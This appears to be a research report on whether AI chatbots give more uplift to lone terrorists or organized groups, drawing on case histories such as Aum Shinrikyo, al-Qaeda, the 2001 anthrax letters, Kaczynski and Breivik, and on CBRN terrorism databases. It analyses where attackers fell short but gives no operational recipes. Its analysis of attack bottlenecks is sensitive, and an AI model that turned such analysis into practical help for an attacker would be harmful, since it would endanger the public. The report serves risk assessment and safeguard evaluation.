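# Does AI assistance matter most for lone attackers or for organized groups?

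## The question, the two kinds of attacker and the four gaps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, draft plans, explain technical subjects and help people troubleshoot problems. Most people use that help for harmless purposes, but some have used it while planning violence. Governments, AI companies and terrorism researchers have spent the past few years trying to establish how much difference the help makes. In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI makes it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

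A lone attacker usually lacks colleagues, training, money and anyone to check the work. An organization has more of all these, so it needs a chatbot less, but it can also do more with a good answer. This difference matters for safeguards, the measures AI developers take to refuse, detect or block harmful use. A company that tests its model only with untrained volunteers could miss how much the model helps a team of specialists. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, ask evaluators to report results separately for each kind of user.

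### Where a lone actor ends and a group begins

A lone actor is one person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organization. An autonomous cell is a group of two to about five people who do the same together. An organized group is a lasting organization with leaders, division of labor and shared resources, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, or Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria.

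Researchers disagree about whether small cells count as lone attackers or as groups. In January 2015, academics and security professionals met in The Hague to define lone-actor terrorism for a European database. They produced two definitions, which Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn (2015) present in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. The consensus definition covers a single, ideologically motivated perpetrator. The working definition adds "(or small cell)" and loosens the test of ideology, so that the database would include borderline cases that analysts could remove later. Some participants thought that peers change how people come to violence, so even a pair differs from one person. Others cared more about detection, and therefore about whether the plotters communicate with anyone outside the cell.

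Later research gives some support to the wider view. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) compared individuals, pairs and group members among 143 people convicted of extremist offences, and found mental health issues significantly more common among both individuals and pairs than among group members. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014), a study of the pursuit of CBRN weapons, pools lone actors with autonomous cells and compares both with formal organizations.

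But the line between lone attackers and groups matters more for the question of AI than it does for mental health. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) counts up to five people as a "lone wolf", provided that no terrorist organization or state directs them. Five people can divide the work, which is one of the main advantages a group has over an individual. Suppose that 1,000 individuals succeed 1% of the time and 50 small cells succeed 10% of the time. Counting both as "lone wolves" raises the category's success rate from 1% to about 1.4%, although no individual has become more dangerous.

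The number of attackers is also a poor guide to their skills and budget. Righetti's examples of lone wolves include both Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. His grading of possible biological attackers separates amateurs from people with relevant doctorates, but both classes range from one to five people. Budgets also overlap. Al-Qaeda spent roughly $900,000 on the September 11 plot, adjusted for inflation, and Righetti's budget range for individuals goes up to $1 million, so al-Qaeda's advantage over a rich individual was mostly something other than money. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, spent around $60 million on its weapons programmes.

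### The four gaps

A capability gap is the difference between what an attacker can do and what the intended attack requires. It has four parts, which also apply to someone opening a restaurant.

Opening a restaurant takes planning, technical knowledge, acquisition and execution. Planning means deciding what to serve, where, and what to do in which order. Technical knowledge includes things such as how to cook the dishes and keep the food safe. Acquisition means getting the money, the lease, the ovens and the ingredients. Execution means serving sixty hot meals on a Friday night. For an attacker, planning and technical knowledge mean much the same as they do for the restaurant owner, acquisition covers materials, money and equipment, and execution covers building, testing, delivering and staying undetected.

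Someone opening a restaurant alone can get a decent business plan and cooking advice from a chatbot in an afternoon, but still has no lease and no one to share the work. A team with a trained chef learns less from the same chatbot, because the chef already knows how to cook, but it can put a good suggestion into practice the same day. Unlike a restaurant, an attacker has to hide, and every purchase, rehearsal and extra helper is another chance of getting caught. A lone attacker therefore has an advantage over a group in staying hidden.

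AI may strengthen that advantage. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that a printed manual cannot answer a follow-up question, while a human mentor can but may be an informant. A chatbot offers some of the mentor's flexibility without involving a second person. They also argue that an attacker who gets help with planning must still acquire the materials, build the device and deploy it unseen. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, could help with some of these steps, though Kempkey and colleagues judge that agents are least developed at deploying the device.

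Tacit knowledge, which sits between technical knowledge and execution, is skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it feels right, but that mainly helps someone who has felt it before. Righetti notes that biologists often describe laboratory skills as tacit. Kempkey and colleagues apply the idea to fighting, arguing that people who have been in a war zone know how to use a weapon under real conditions and get past countermeasures, which downloading software does not teach. Researchers disagree about how high this barrier is, and Chan and colleagues cite work on both sides.

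*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats each stage of a cyberattack as necessary, so it calculates the chance of overall success by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. The same arithmetic works for the four gaps. An imaginary attacker might have an 80% chance of a workable plan, 10% of getting the technical side right, 50% of obtaining what the plan needs and 25% of carrying it out, which gives a 1% chance of overall success. If AI raises the technical figure from 10% to 30%, the overall chance rises to 3%.

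Now suppose the chance of carrying the attack out is one in a thousand. Perfect advice on everything else would still leave the attacker's overall chance of success at one in a thousand, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. Execution is then the binding gap, the one that stops the attack even when the others are closed.

Real attacks are rarely this simple. Many of the experts whom Righetti interviewed denied that any single technical step blocks all attempts at epidemic terrorism. They instead compared the defences to Swiss cheese, with several layers that each have holes. Removing one layer raises the risk somewhat, and removing two can multiply it. Murray and colleagues also allow for stages where either of two techniques will work, so failing at one does not end the attack.

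An attacker can also choose an easier method. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A lone actor's lack of knowledge matters only for attacks that require it. Driving a car into a crowd leaves almost no technical gap for a chatbot to close.

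### Relative uplift and added harm

Uplift is what AI adds to an attacker's chance of success beyond what the internet, books and other people already provide. A chatbot that only repeats the first page of search results adds convenience but no uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore want experiments in which the people without AI may still use web search and other ordinary resources. They measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold gain. Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the same ratio for the probability that a whole attack succeeds. The two measures can differ a good deal in practice, because a fivefold better score on a written test need not make an attack five times as likely to succeed.

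This kind of ratio measures relative uplift, which is how many times more likely success becomes. Added harm is the extra expected damage across all attackers of one kind. It depends on how many of them there are, how much their chances of success rise and how much damage each success does. An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ.

| | Lone actors | Organized groups |
|---|---|---|
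| Number of attackers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 30% |
| Chance of success with AI | 3% | 40% |
| Deaths per success | 5 | 100 |
| Expected deaths without AI | 50 | 300 |
| Expected deaths with AI | 150 | 400 |
| **Relative uplift** | **3 times** | **1.33 times** |
| **Added harm** | **100 deaths** | **100 deaths** |

The lone actors' chances have tripled and the groups' have risen by a third, yet each side adds 100 expected deaths. The reason is visible in the formula:

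Added harm = expected deaths without AI × (relative uplift − 1)

For the lone actors that is 50 × 2, and for the groups 300 × ⅓, so both come to 100. A small multiplier can give the same result as a large one when it applies to a larger starting harm.

Changing one number in the table breaks the tie. If each successful group attack kills 200 people, the groups add 200 deaths and the lone actors still add 100. If instead there are 2,000 lone actors and the rest of the table stays the same, the lone actors add 200 deaths and the groups add 100. Relative uplift is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from it whose uplift does more damage. That also depends on the number of attackers and the size of their attacks, which are both hard to estimate.

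Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio is least reliable as a measure of harm when the attacker's chance of success without AI is very small. If that chance is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense as a warning, but the added harm could still be small. For example, if a thousand lone actors each go from no chance of success to one in a thousand, and each success kills five people, AI adds five expected deaths.

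It could also mean a great deal if the weapon causes an epidemic. A virus that spreads from person to person can kill many people without a large organization behind it, so lone actors can't be assumed to do little damage. Righetti concentrates on amateurs who have little chance of success today, and on a weapon that could kill more than 100,000 people.

The table also keeps the number of people who try fixed, though AI might change it. Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm as attempt rate times success rate times severity, and Murray and colleagues split the attempts further into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. If the prospect of AI help led another 500 lone actors in the example to try, each with a 3% chance of success, they would add 75 expected deaths, which the ratio of 3 would not reflect.

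### Three answers

Lone actors gain the most from AI because they lack more of what an attack requires. Righetti argues that AI helps little if an attacker can already succeed, and that amateurs who cannot succeed today have the most room to gain.

Organized groups gain the most from AI assistance because they can act on the advice. Chan and colleagues argue that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but are then held back by their own limits, while organized groups pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into operations.

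Neither lone attackers nor organized groups have gained much from AI so far. Kempkey and colleagues count several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planning involved AI, but find limited evidence that it substantially improved the outcome over older methods.

The case for lone actors and the case for groups can both be right, because the first is mostly about relative uplift and the second mostly about added harm. Chan and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced equipment are available to use it. The sceptical answer is about the record to date, so either of the other two could still be right about the future. It also relies on cases that became public, and a group that made good use of a chatbot has little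 reason to disclose it.

CSIS takes a position between the sceptics and those who worry about lone actors. It expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but doubts that it can replace the trust, money and experience behind advanced operations.

The question may have no general answer. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The result is tentative because most of their figures came from language models playing the part of experts, but it is a reason to compare lone actors and groups separately for each type of attack.

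## Case histories from before AI: where attackers fell short

Before chatbots, an attacker who got stuck had to rely on books, the internet, trial and error or another person. Investigators and scholars have studied a few attackers from that period closely enough to say roughly where each one got stuck. They include two organized groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and two lone actors, Ted Kaczynski and Anders Breivik. They also include the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, who acted alone according to the US government. Using a chatbot is roughly like having a knowledgeable adviser available at any hour, so each case raises the question of whether such an adviser would have changed the result.

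### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum started in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. After Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes, he set out to start the apocalypse himself.

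Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the group's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed former leaders of the group in prison from 2008 on, so much of their account depends on memories of events some fifteen years earlier. Bleek draws on their study and worked on its early stages, so his account is not an independent check on theirs.

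Aum made a serious effort with two biological agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 its members released what they believed was the toxin near several targets, and apparently nobody fell ill. They began working on anthrax in 1992, released it the following year without harming anyone, then went back to the toxin and failed again. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness. The biological effort lasted about six years and cost about $10 million.

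Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never acquired a harmful strain of either bacterium. Secrecy had a lot to do with that failure, because the group avoided legitimate sources for fear that the police would trace a purchase. He also doubts that a harmful strain would have been enough. Aum would probably have struggled to grow it, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves before they hurt many other people.

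One piece of advice rarely fixes a failure with this many causes. A project with four stages, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 0.16% chance of succeeding overall. An adviser who raises one stage to 80% lifts the total to only 0.64%, while one who raises all four to 50% lifts it to about 6%. Modest help at every stage can therefore do more than excellent help at one stage, and a chatbot can help with more subjects than any single expert. But this works only if advice is useful at every stage, and Aum's experience gives some reason to doubt that it is.

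Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological programme, had done doctoral studies in virology and was not a specialist in bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo's training made him seem qualified but had not given him this tacit knowledge.

Aum's leaders made things worse. CNAS reports that senior members ran the weapons projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. When the group tested its supposed toxin on mice, the mice stayed healthy, but Aum released it anyway. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) found similar problems in the nuclear and chemical work, which they blame on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Several members visited the Tesla archive in Serbia to research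 earthquake machines.

Fear of the police also delayed Aum. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not return to biological weapons until 1992. CNAS describes Japanese law enforcement as remarkably lax but credits its occasional interventions with halting the weapons programmes several times.

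The chemical programme went better. Danzig attributes this to the fact that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, which is much less true of someone working with living organisms. In 1994 Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case against it. The judges survived, but nearby residents died. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, Aum released sarin in the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, and two more victims died years later.

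Asahara wanted an apocalypse, but Aum never learned to spread its chemical or biological weapons with any precision, according to *Study*, a Fox News report on the CNAS findings. In the sarin attacks, then, the group had largely overcome the technical obstacles, and poor execution limited the harm.

A good AI adviser might have helped the biological programme somewhat, because Endo could safely have asked it what he would have asked a bacteriologist. But Aum already had the most important information it needed from the healthy mice, and its leaders ignored it. More worryingly, sound advice might have persuaded Aum to give up on biology in 1990 and put all its money and people into sarin.

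### Whether groups escape the knowledge gap

A group with scientists can fail even though, in theory, it has the knowledge it needs. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that Aum had impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, and takes its failure as a sign of how demanding mass-casualty bioterrorism is.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, looks for the reason in how weapons programmes organize their work. She studied the American and Soviet programmes along with smaller ones, including South Africa's and Aum's, and found that success depended on management, structure and the social setting as well as on information and expertise. A large technical project needs several specialists, each of whom understands only part of it, and they solve problems by working side by side. Secrecy interferes with this because keeping members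 apart, which limits what any one of them can betray, also limits how much they can teach each other.

State programmes with far more money than Aum ran into trouble too. South Africa spent over $30 million over twelve years and produced only poisons for assassinations. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over six decades and turned several natural pathogens into weapons, but its work on engineered ones apparently never got past the exploratory stage. So Aum's strange beliefs can't fully explain its failure.

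Bleek gives more weight to incompetence. He thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that future groups may be less inept. The disagreement affects how much AI could add. If bungling was the main problem, a disciplined group could make considerable progress without a chatbot, while an undisciplined one would waste the chatbot's advice as Aum wasted its test results. If the main problem was a skill that nobody in the group had, AI's contribution depends on how much of that skill a chatbot can convey in words.

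George Mason University (2024), introducing a podcast with Ouagrham-Gormley, argued firmly that even AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. This is reasonable for laboratory machines but less convincing for chatbots, which can explain how to use both themselves and the next tool, and which have improved enormously since January 2024. The argument about management holds up better, because leaders can ignore even good advice.

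Aum did close the knowledge gap with sarin, because it had trained chemists and the task suited their training. Danzig and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, that people who make conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Groups seem to close the knowledge gap when they have not just scientists but a member with the right training, and the work resembles what that member already does.

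A lasting group can also keep trying after it fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. Danzig compared such repeated attempts to Russian roulette. Aum kept trying for about five years. Police pressure reduces the number of attempts a group can make, and faster trial and error increases it. An AI that only speeds up troubleshooting could therefore matter to a group that already has experts.

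### Al-Qaeda's search for specialists

Al-Qaeda had less scientific talent than Aum when it began pursuing CBRN weapons. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. By contrast, Bleek reports that Asahara decided after his own failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

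Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest way to start a biological weapons programme. Al-Qaeda approached a Pakistani microbiologist and then recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology in the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. In 2005 a US presidential commission on intelligence concluded that the programme had got further than American agencies believed before the war in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda lost the laboratory in the US-led invasion in late 2001, and there is no public evidence that it ever had a working biological weapon.

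Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort stalled because the group could not acquire nuclear material. The 9/11 Commission found that in the 1990s al-Qaeda apparently bought a cylinder of supposed uranium that turned out to be bogus. In August 2001 bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, but expertise in a civilian or military nuclear programme is not the same as knowing how to design a bomb, and even the best advice would not have given him the material for one.

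For the biological work, acquiring technical knowledge seems to have taken longest, since al-Qaeda spent about two years looking for the right people. A chatbot might have shortened Zawahiri's search by telling him early on what kind of specialist he needed and which ideas were hopeless. But he wanted someone to do the laboratory work as well as explain it, and once Sufaat was in place, the project lacked time more than advice.

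The attack that made al-Qaeda notorious used none of these weapons. On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with airliners. That plot also required tacit knowledge, which al-Qaeda got by sending men to ordinary flight schools. A group can buy some practical skills from teachers who don't know what the lessons are for, but no ordinary course teaches students to grow a pathogen for use as a weapon.

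High aims can also hold a group back. According to George Tenet, then head of the CIA, Zawahiri called off a planned chemical attack in New York in 2003 because he wanted "something better". Leaders who insist on a spectacular attack widen the gap between what they want and what their group can do, as Asahara did when he asked a virologist and a few assistants for the means to end the world.

### The anthrax letters

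In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, according to an official statement reproduced in beSpacific's *AP*. He took his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

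His guilt is open to doubt. Investigators had previously suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) devotes a section to clearing him. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. Some of Ivins's former colleagues never believed he did it.

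If Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, his profession had closed the four gaps before he started. He had decades of practice with the organism, a laboratory, and an employer that trusted him with both. The first letters went out within a week or so of September 11, but he had built up his skill and access over a long career, which he presumably didn't begin with an attack in mind. Even if the government had the wrong man, the attacker used a strain that laboratories kept for research, so access to a laboratory probably explains more about the attack than cleverness does.

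The attacker's choices limited the harm. He sent only a handful of letters, and some of them named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin. The government theorized that Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine research, which would not have required many deaths. Better advice would have added nothing, because Ivins was the kind of expert other attackers would have wanted to consult.

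Personnel screening was a bigger factor in the Ivins case. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* describes how a federal judge authorized an expert panel to study Ivins's psychiatric history. The panel concluded that he would have lost his security clearance if the Army had known about this history.

### Kaczynski and Breivik

Ted Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. His education did not cover explosives, and more than seven years passed between his first bomb and his first killing. He complained in his journal that he could not seem to make a lethal bomb.

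By the CNAS rule of thumb, Kaczynski should have needed only days. The rule presumably describes people who already know what they are doing, but Kaczynski had to teach himself. He waited a long time between attempts and learned how each had gone only from newspaper reports. Acquiring technical knowledge took him longest, and building each device by hand limited the harm even after he had learned how.

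Of these attackers, Kaczynski is the one better advice would most plausibly have helped, though he probably wouldn't have consulted a computer, since he was trying to bring down industrial society. An adviser who could answer follow-up questions might have saved him years, and some of the people he injured in those years might have died instead. He had nobody to learn from because he worked in isolation, which also protected him from informants. The FBI found him only after newspapers published his manifesto in 1995 and his brother recognized the ideas and phrasing.

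Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on July 22, 2011. A car bomb in Oslo killed eight, and the other 69 died at a youth camp on the island of Utøya, nearly all from gunshots. He had savings from selling fake diplomas, a rented farm where nobody disturbed him, and several years with little else to do.

Anders Breivik fell well short of what he had in mind. His manifesto advocated biological weapons, including anthrax, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or could have produced it. He told the court that he had planned several bombs, but found the first far harder to build than he expected and turned to shooting instead. Acquiring the materials and building the bomb took him longest. He achieved more with each method that was less technically difficult. He killed more than three times as many people with guns, the simplest method, as Aum did in its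 two main sarin attacks.

Better advice might have given Breivik a second bomb, but that would not necessarily have raised the death toll, since he might then have left out the shooting. Technical advice would have helped him little in the shooting on Utøya. The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in 2012 that the police could realistically have reached the island and stopped him sooner. It also found that the authorities could have prevented the Oslo bombing if they had implemented security measures they had already approved. The police response therefore determined the number of deaths at least as much as Breivik's skill did.

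None of these three men was a typical lone actor. Ivins, if he was the attacker, had training and access that perhaps a few hundred people in the world shared. Kaczynski had the patience to keep going through years of failure that would have discouraged almost anyone. Breivik had money, privacy and time. Very few people who fantasize about an attack have any of these advantages.

AI could replace some of these advantages more easily than others. A chatbot can substitute for part of a technical education, but it can't give anyone access to a laboratory. AI's effect on how much patience an attack requires may matter most, and it is the hardest to measure. Nearly everyone who starts a seven-year project will give up or get caught. If AI shortened the project to one year, more of them would finish, even if the best attackers got no better. Historical cases can't confirm this, because the people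 who gave up left little trace.

### The cases against the four gaps

The table scores each gap as closed, partly closed or open relative to the attacker's goal, so a gap is easier to close when the plan is modest. The scores are judgements, and the row for the anthrax letters assumes that Ivins sent them.

| Case | Planning | Technical knowledge | Acquisition | Execution | What took longest | What limited the harm | Would better advice have helped? |
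|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open | Technical knowledge | Probably no harmful agent | Somewhat, if leaders had listened |
| Aum, chemical | Partly closed | Mostly closed | Closed | Partly closed | Execution | Execution | A little |
| Al-Qaeda, CBRN | Partly closed | Open | Open | Untested | Technical knowledge | Loss of its Afghan base; no nuclear material | Possibly, given more time |
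| Anthrax letters (Ivins) | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | His scientific career | His own choices | No |
| Kaczynski | Closed | Open for years, then closed | Closed | Partly closed | Technical knowledge | Small bombs, built one at a time | Yes, probably by years |
| Breivik | Closed | Partly closed | Closed | Partly closed | Acquisition and building | A weaker bombing than planned; eventual arrest | Perhaps with the bomb, hardly with the shooting |

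Lone actors look more capable than groups in this table mostly because the groups became famous for their ambition and the lone actors for their success. Aum and al-Qaeda's weapons programmes attract study because they attempted something extraordinary, and would have done so even if they had never hurt anyone. A lone actor usually has to kill people before anyone writes a book about him.

The same problem affects the evidence on where attackers fell short. Someone who gives up at the planning stage leaves no crime scene, and police may never learn about him. The three lone actors all appear to have managed the planning because people who could not plan never became cases. If AI helps mainly with planning, well-known attackers are the wrong people to study for signs of its effect.

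Hindsight also makes the explanations look firmer than they are. Analysts know that Aum's biological weapons failed, so they look for mistakes and find plenty, but successful projects have wrong turns and boastful managers too. If one of the releases had killed thousands of people, analysts could have used the same facts about Aum's money, premises and scientists to explain why it was bound to succeed. Some of the evidence also comes from the attackers, and both Breivik in court and Aum's leaders in prison had reasons to tell the story in a particular way.

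A few cases can show that a gap can stop an attack. To find out how often each gap does so, researchers need to count the failed, foiled and abandoned plots as well as the famous ones.

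## What databases show about lone actors and groups

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles the POICN database, which covers people and groups outside government who sought or used CBRN weapons since 1990, mostly for ideological reasons. Besides the famous cases, it includes plots that police broke up or the attackers dropped, provided that a public source reported them.

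### CBRN plots

Ackerman and Pinson used the POICN database to compare formal organizations with lone actors and cells. Pinson presented figures from the comparison in a talk, which START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarizes. The sample included 458 events from 1990 to 2011, and lone actors or cells were behind 14% of them, or about 64. Their events ended in an attack 51% of the time, compared with 42% for formal organizations.

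That looks like a small advantage for lone actors, but with only 64 events, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The database probably also misses more failures by lone actors than by groups, because someone who gives up while working alone may never have told anyone.

Another explanation, from Ackerman and Pinson, is that lone actors and cells largely fit their CBRN ambitions to their abilities. Their plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organizations. People who choose something within their reach will often succeed, but their success is little evidence of what else they could have done.

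The choice of chemical strongly affects whether a plot reaches the point of use. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) lists the chemicals in POICN up to 2020. All 24 incidents with butyric acid, a foul-smelling industrial chemical, reached the point of use, compared with 13 of the 34 incidents with the nerve agents sarin and VX.

The comparison between lone actors and groups also changes if one counts attackers instead of events. In the National Academies' figures, 8 of the 38 individuals who took an interest in chemical weapons used one (21%), compared with 6 of 18 cells (33%) and 28 of 78 organizations (36%). Repeated attempts give organizations an advantage in this count. The Islamic State, the jihadist organization that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, accounts for 43 chemical incidents, 31 of which involved the use of a chemical. The percentages are rough because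 nobody knows who was behind another 58 uses, and some of those attackers may have been individuals.

Lone actors may have become more prominent since Ackerman and Pinson's study. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) attributes 18 of the 38 CBRN cases since 2012 to lone actors and cells. That share, 47%, is much higher than 14%, but it is based on few cases, and START later added more events from those years.

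### Insurgents and poisoners

START has since updated the database to 2024. According to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), it now holds 593 events, 284 of them attacks or attempted attacks. Formal groups account for 64% of the events, individuals for 14% and cells for 8%, with the rest unknown. Binder's cells have two to nine members, so some are larger than what other researchers would call a cell.

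The most capable groups in these data are insurgents, who fight wars, often from territory they control. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder finds that over the past 40 years insurgents have become more sophisticated in the chemicals they use and in how they use them. He gives no measure of sophistication, but the history of the Islamic State fits his finding. Ackerman and Jacome recount that its forerunners in Iraq added chlorine to car bombs in 2007, and that the Islamic State later used mustard agent against Kurdish fighters. Binder found no similar progress with biological or radiological weapons, in which insurgents have shown little more than curiosity.

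Territory gives a group time and somewhere to practise. Ackerman and Jacome point out that the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, built working submarines at jungle bases. They think groups can succeed at such projects if they have money, expertise, a safe haven and a culture of learning. A chatbot can supply some of the expertise and perhaps help with the learning, but it can't provide a safe haven, so insurgents who already have one are better placed to use its advice than a person in a rented flat.

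Most individuals who turn to poisons are criminals, and POICN leaves out most of these criminals. START's separate database of attackers, which includes criminals, lists 541 people, 184 of whom acted alone. By Binder's count, 136 of those 184 had criminal motives, such as a grudge against an employer. Twelve individuals killed at least five people each, 203 in all, and all twelve were criminals. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not.

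This fits poorly with the view that a lack of technical knowledge is what holds lone actors back. Using an earlier version of the same data, the National Academies reported that better-educated attackers were more likely to succeed in using a chemical or biological agent. Both findings rest on incomplete records, since START doesn't know the education of 393 of the 541 attackers in its data. They can both be true, because an ambitious weapon may require a chemist, while many poisonings only require access to a poison and to the victims. Binder notes that the criminals were often insiders. For example, one criminal organization in Hawaii released an irritant gas in nightclubs, and it had access to the gas through its own pest-control company. Attackers like these have little need for a chatbot's explanations.

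### How rare the attacks are

Binder finds that chemical agents account for 77% of CBRN terrorism events and 84% of attacks. Only 28 attacks or attempts involved a biological agent, and all those since 2011 used toxins such as ricin, which are poisonous but can't spread from person to person.

Biological terrorism has killed very few people. Terrorists carried out 33 attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, according to *From pandemics to preparedness*, and Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) counted nine deaths from them. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 19 biological deaths in START's data for 1990 to 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only the 2001 anthrax letters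 killed anyone.

The chemical death toll is larger and much less certain. Tin and colleagues count 965 deaths from 1990 to 2020. Binder, using a later version of the same database, counts only 546 from all CBRN attacks up to 2024. The National Academies give a range from 150 to more than 900 for chemical terrorism, because a few disputed events make up much of the total. One is a poisoning by the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communist movement, that reportedly killed 200 people in 1996. Fewer than a dozen attackers caused most of the casualties, and about 80% of the chemical attackers killed nobody.

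If AI had tripled the nine deaths from biological attacks, it would have added only 18 deaths in fifty years. The low toll is good evidence that bioterrorism is hard or unpopular. But the record contains no deliberate epidemic, so it can't show how many people one would kill.

Low numbers also make any effect of AI hard to detect. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports 353 chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, another large collection of attacks. The yearly number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five in 2020 and 2021. If AI doubled a rate of four attacks a year, the increase would be hard to tell from normal yearly variation.

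### How lone actors prepare conventional attacks

Most lone actors use guns or try to build bombs. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined the backgrounds and behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists. It found no common profile, but the attacks were rarely impulsive. Other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence. Many attackers were socially isolated, though many also had dealings with a wider movement.

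Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, looked more closely at 55 lone actors, 43 of them from Gill and colleagues' sample. They picked cases with plenty of information about the preparations, which may favour people who prepared a lot or hid it badly. About three quarters of the 55 carried out an attack, and police arrested the others at an advanced stage. The findings fit the four gaps fairly well:

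| Gap | What Schuurman and colleagues found among 55 lone actors |
|---|---|
| Planning | 71% did at least rudimentary planning; 38% scouted a target in person |
| Technical knowledge | 15% had a military or paramilitary background; 35% took firearms training |
| Acquisition | 62% chose firearms and 44% tried to make explosives; 13% sought extra money |
| Execution | 33% practised shooting; 26% took steps to keep the plot secret; 24% tried to hide weapons or materials |

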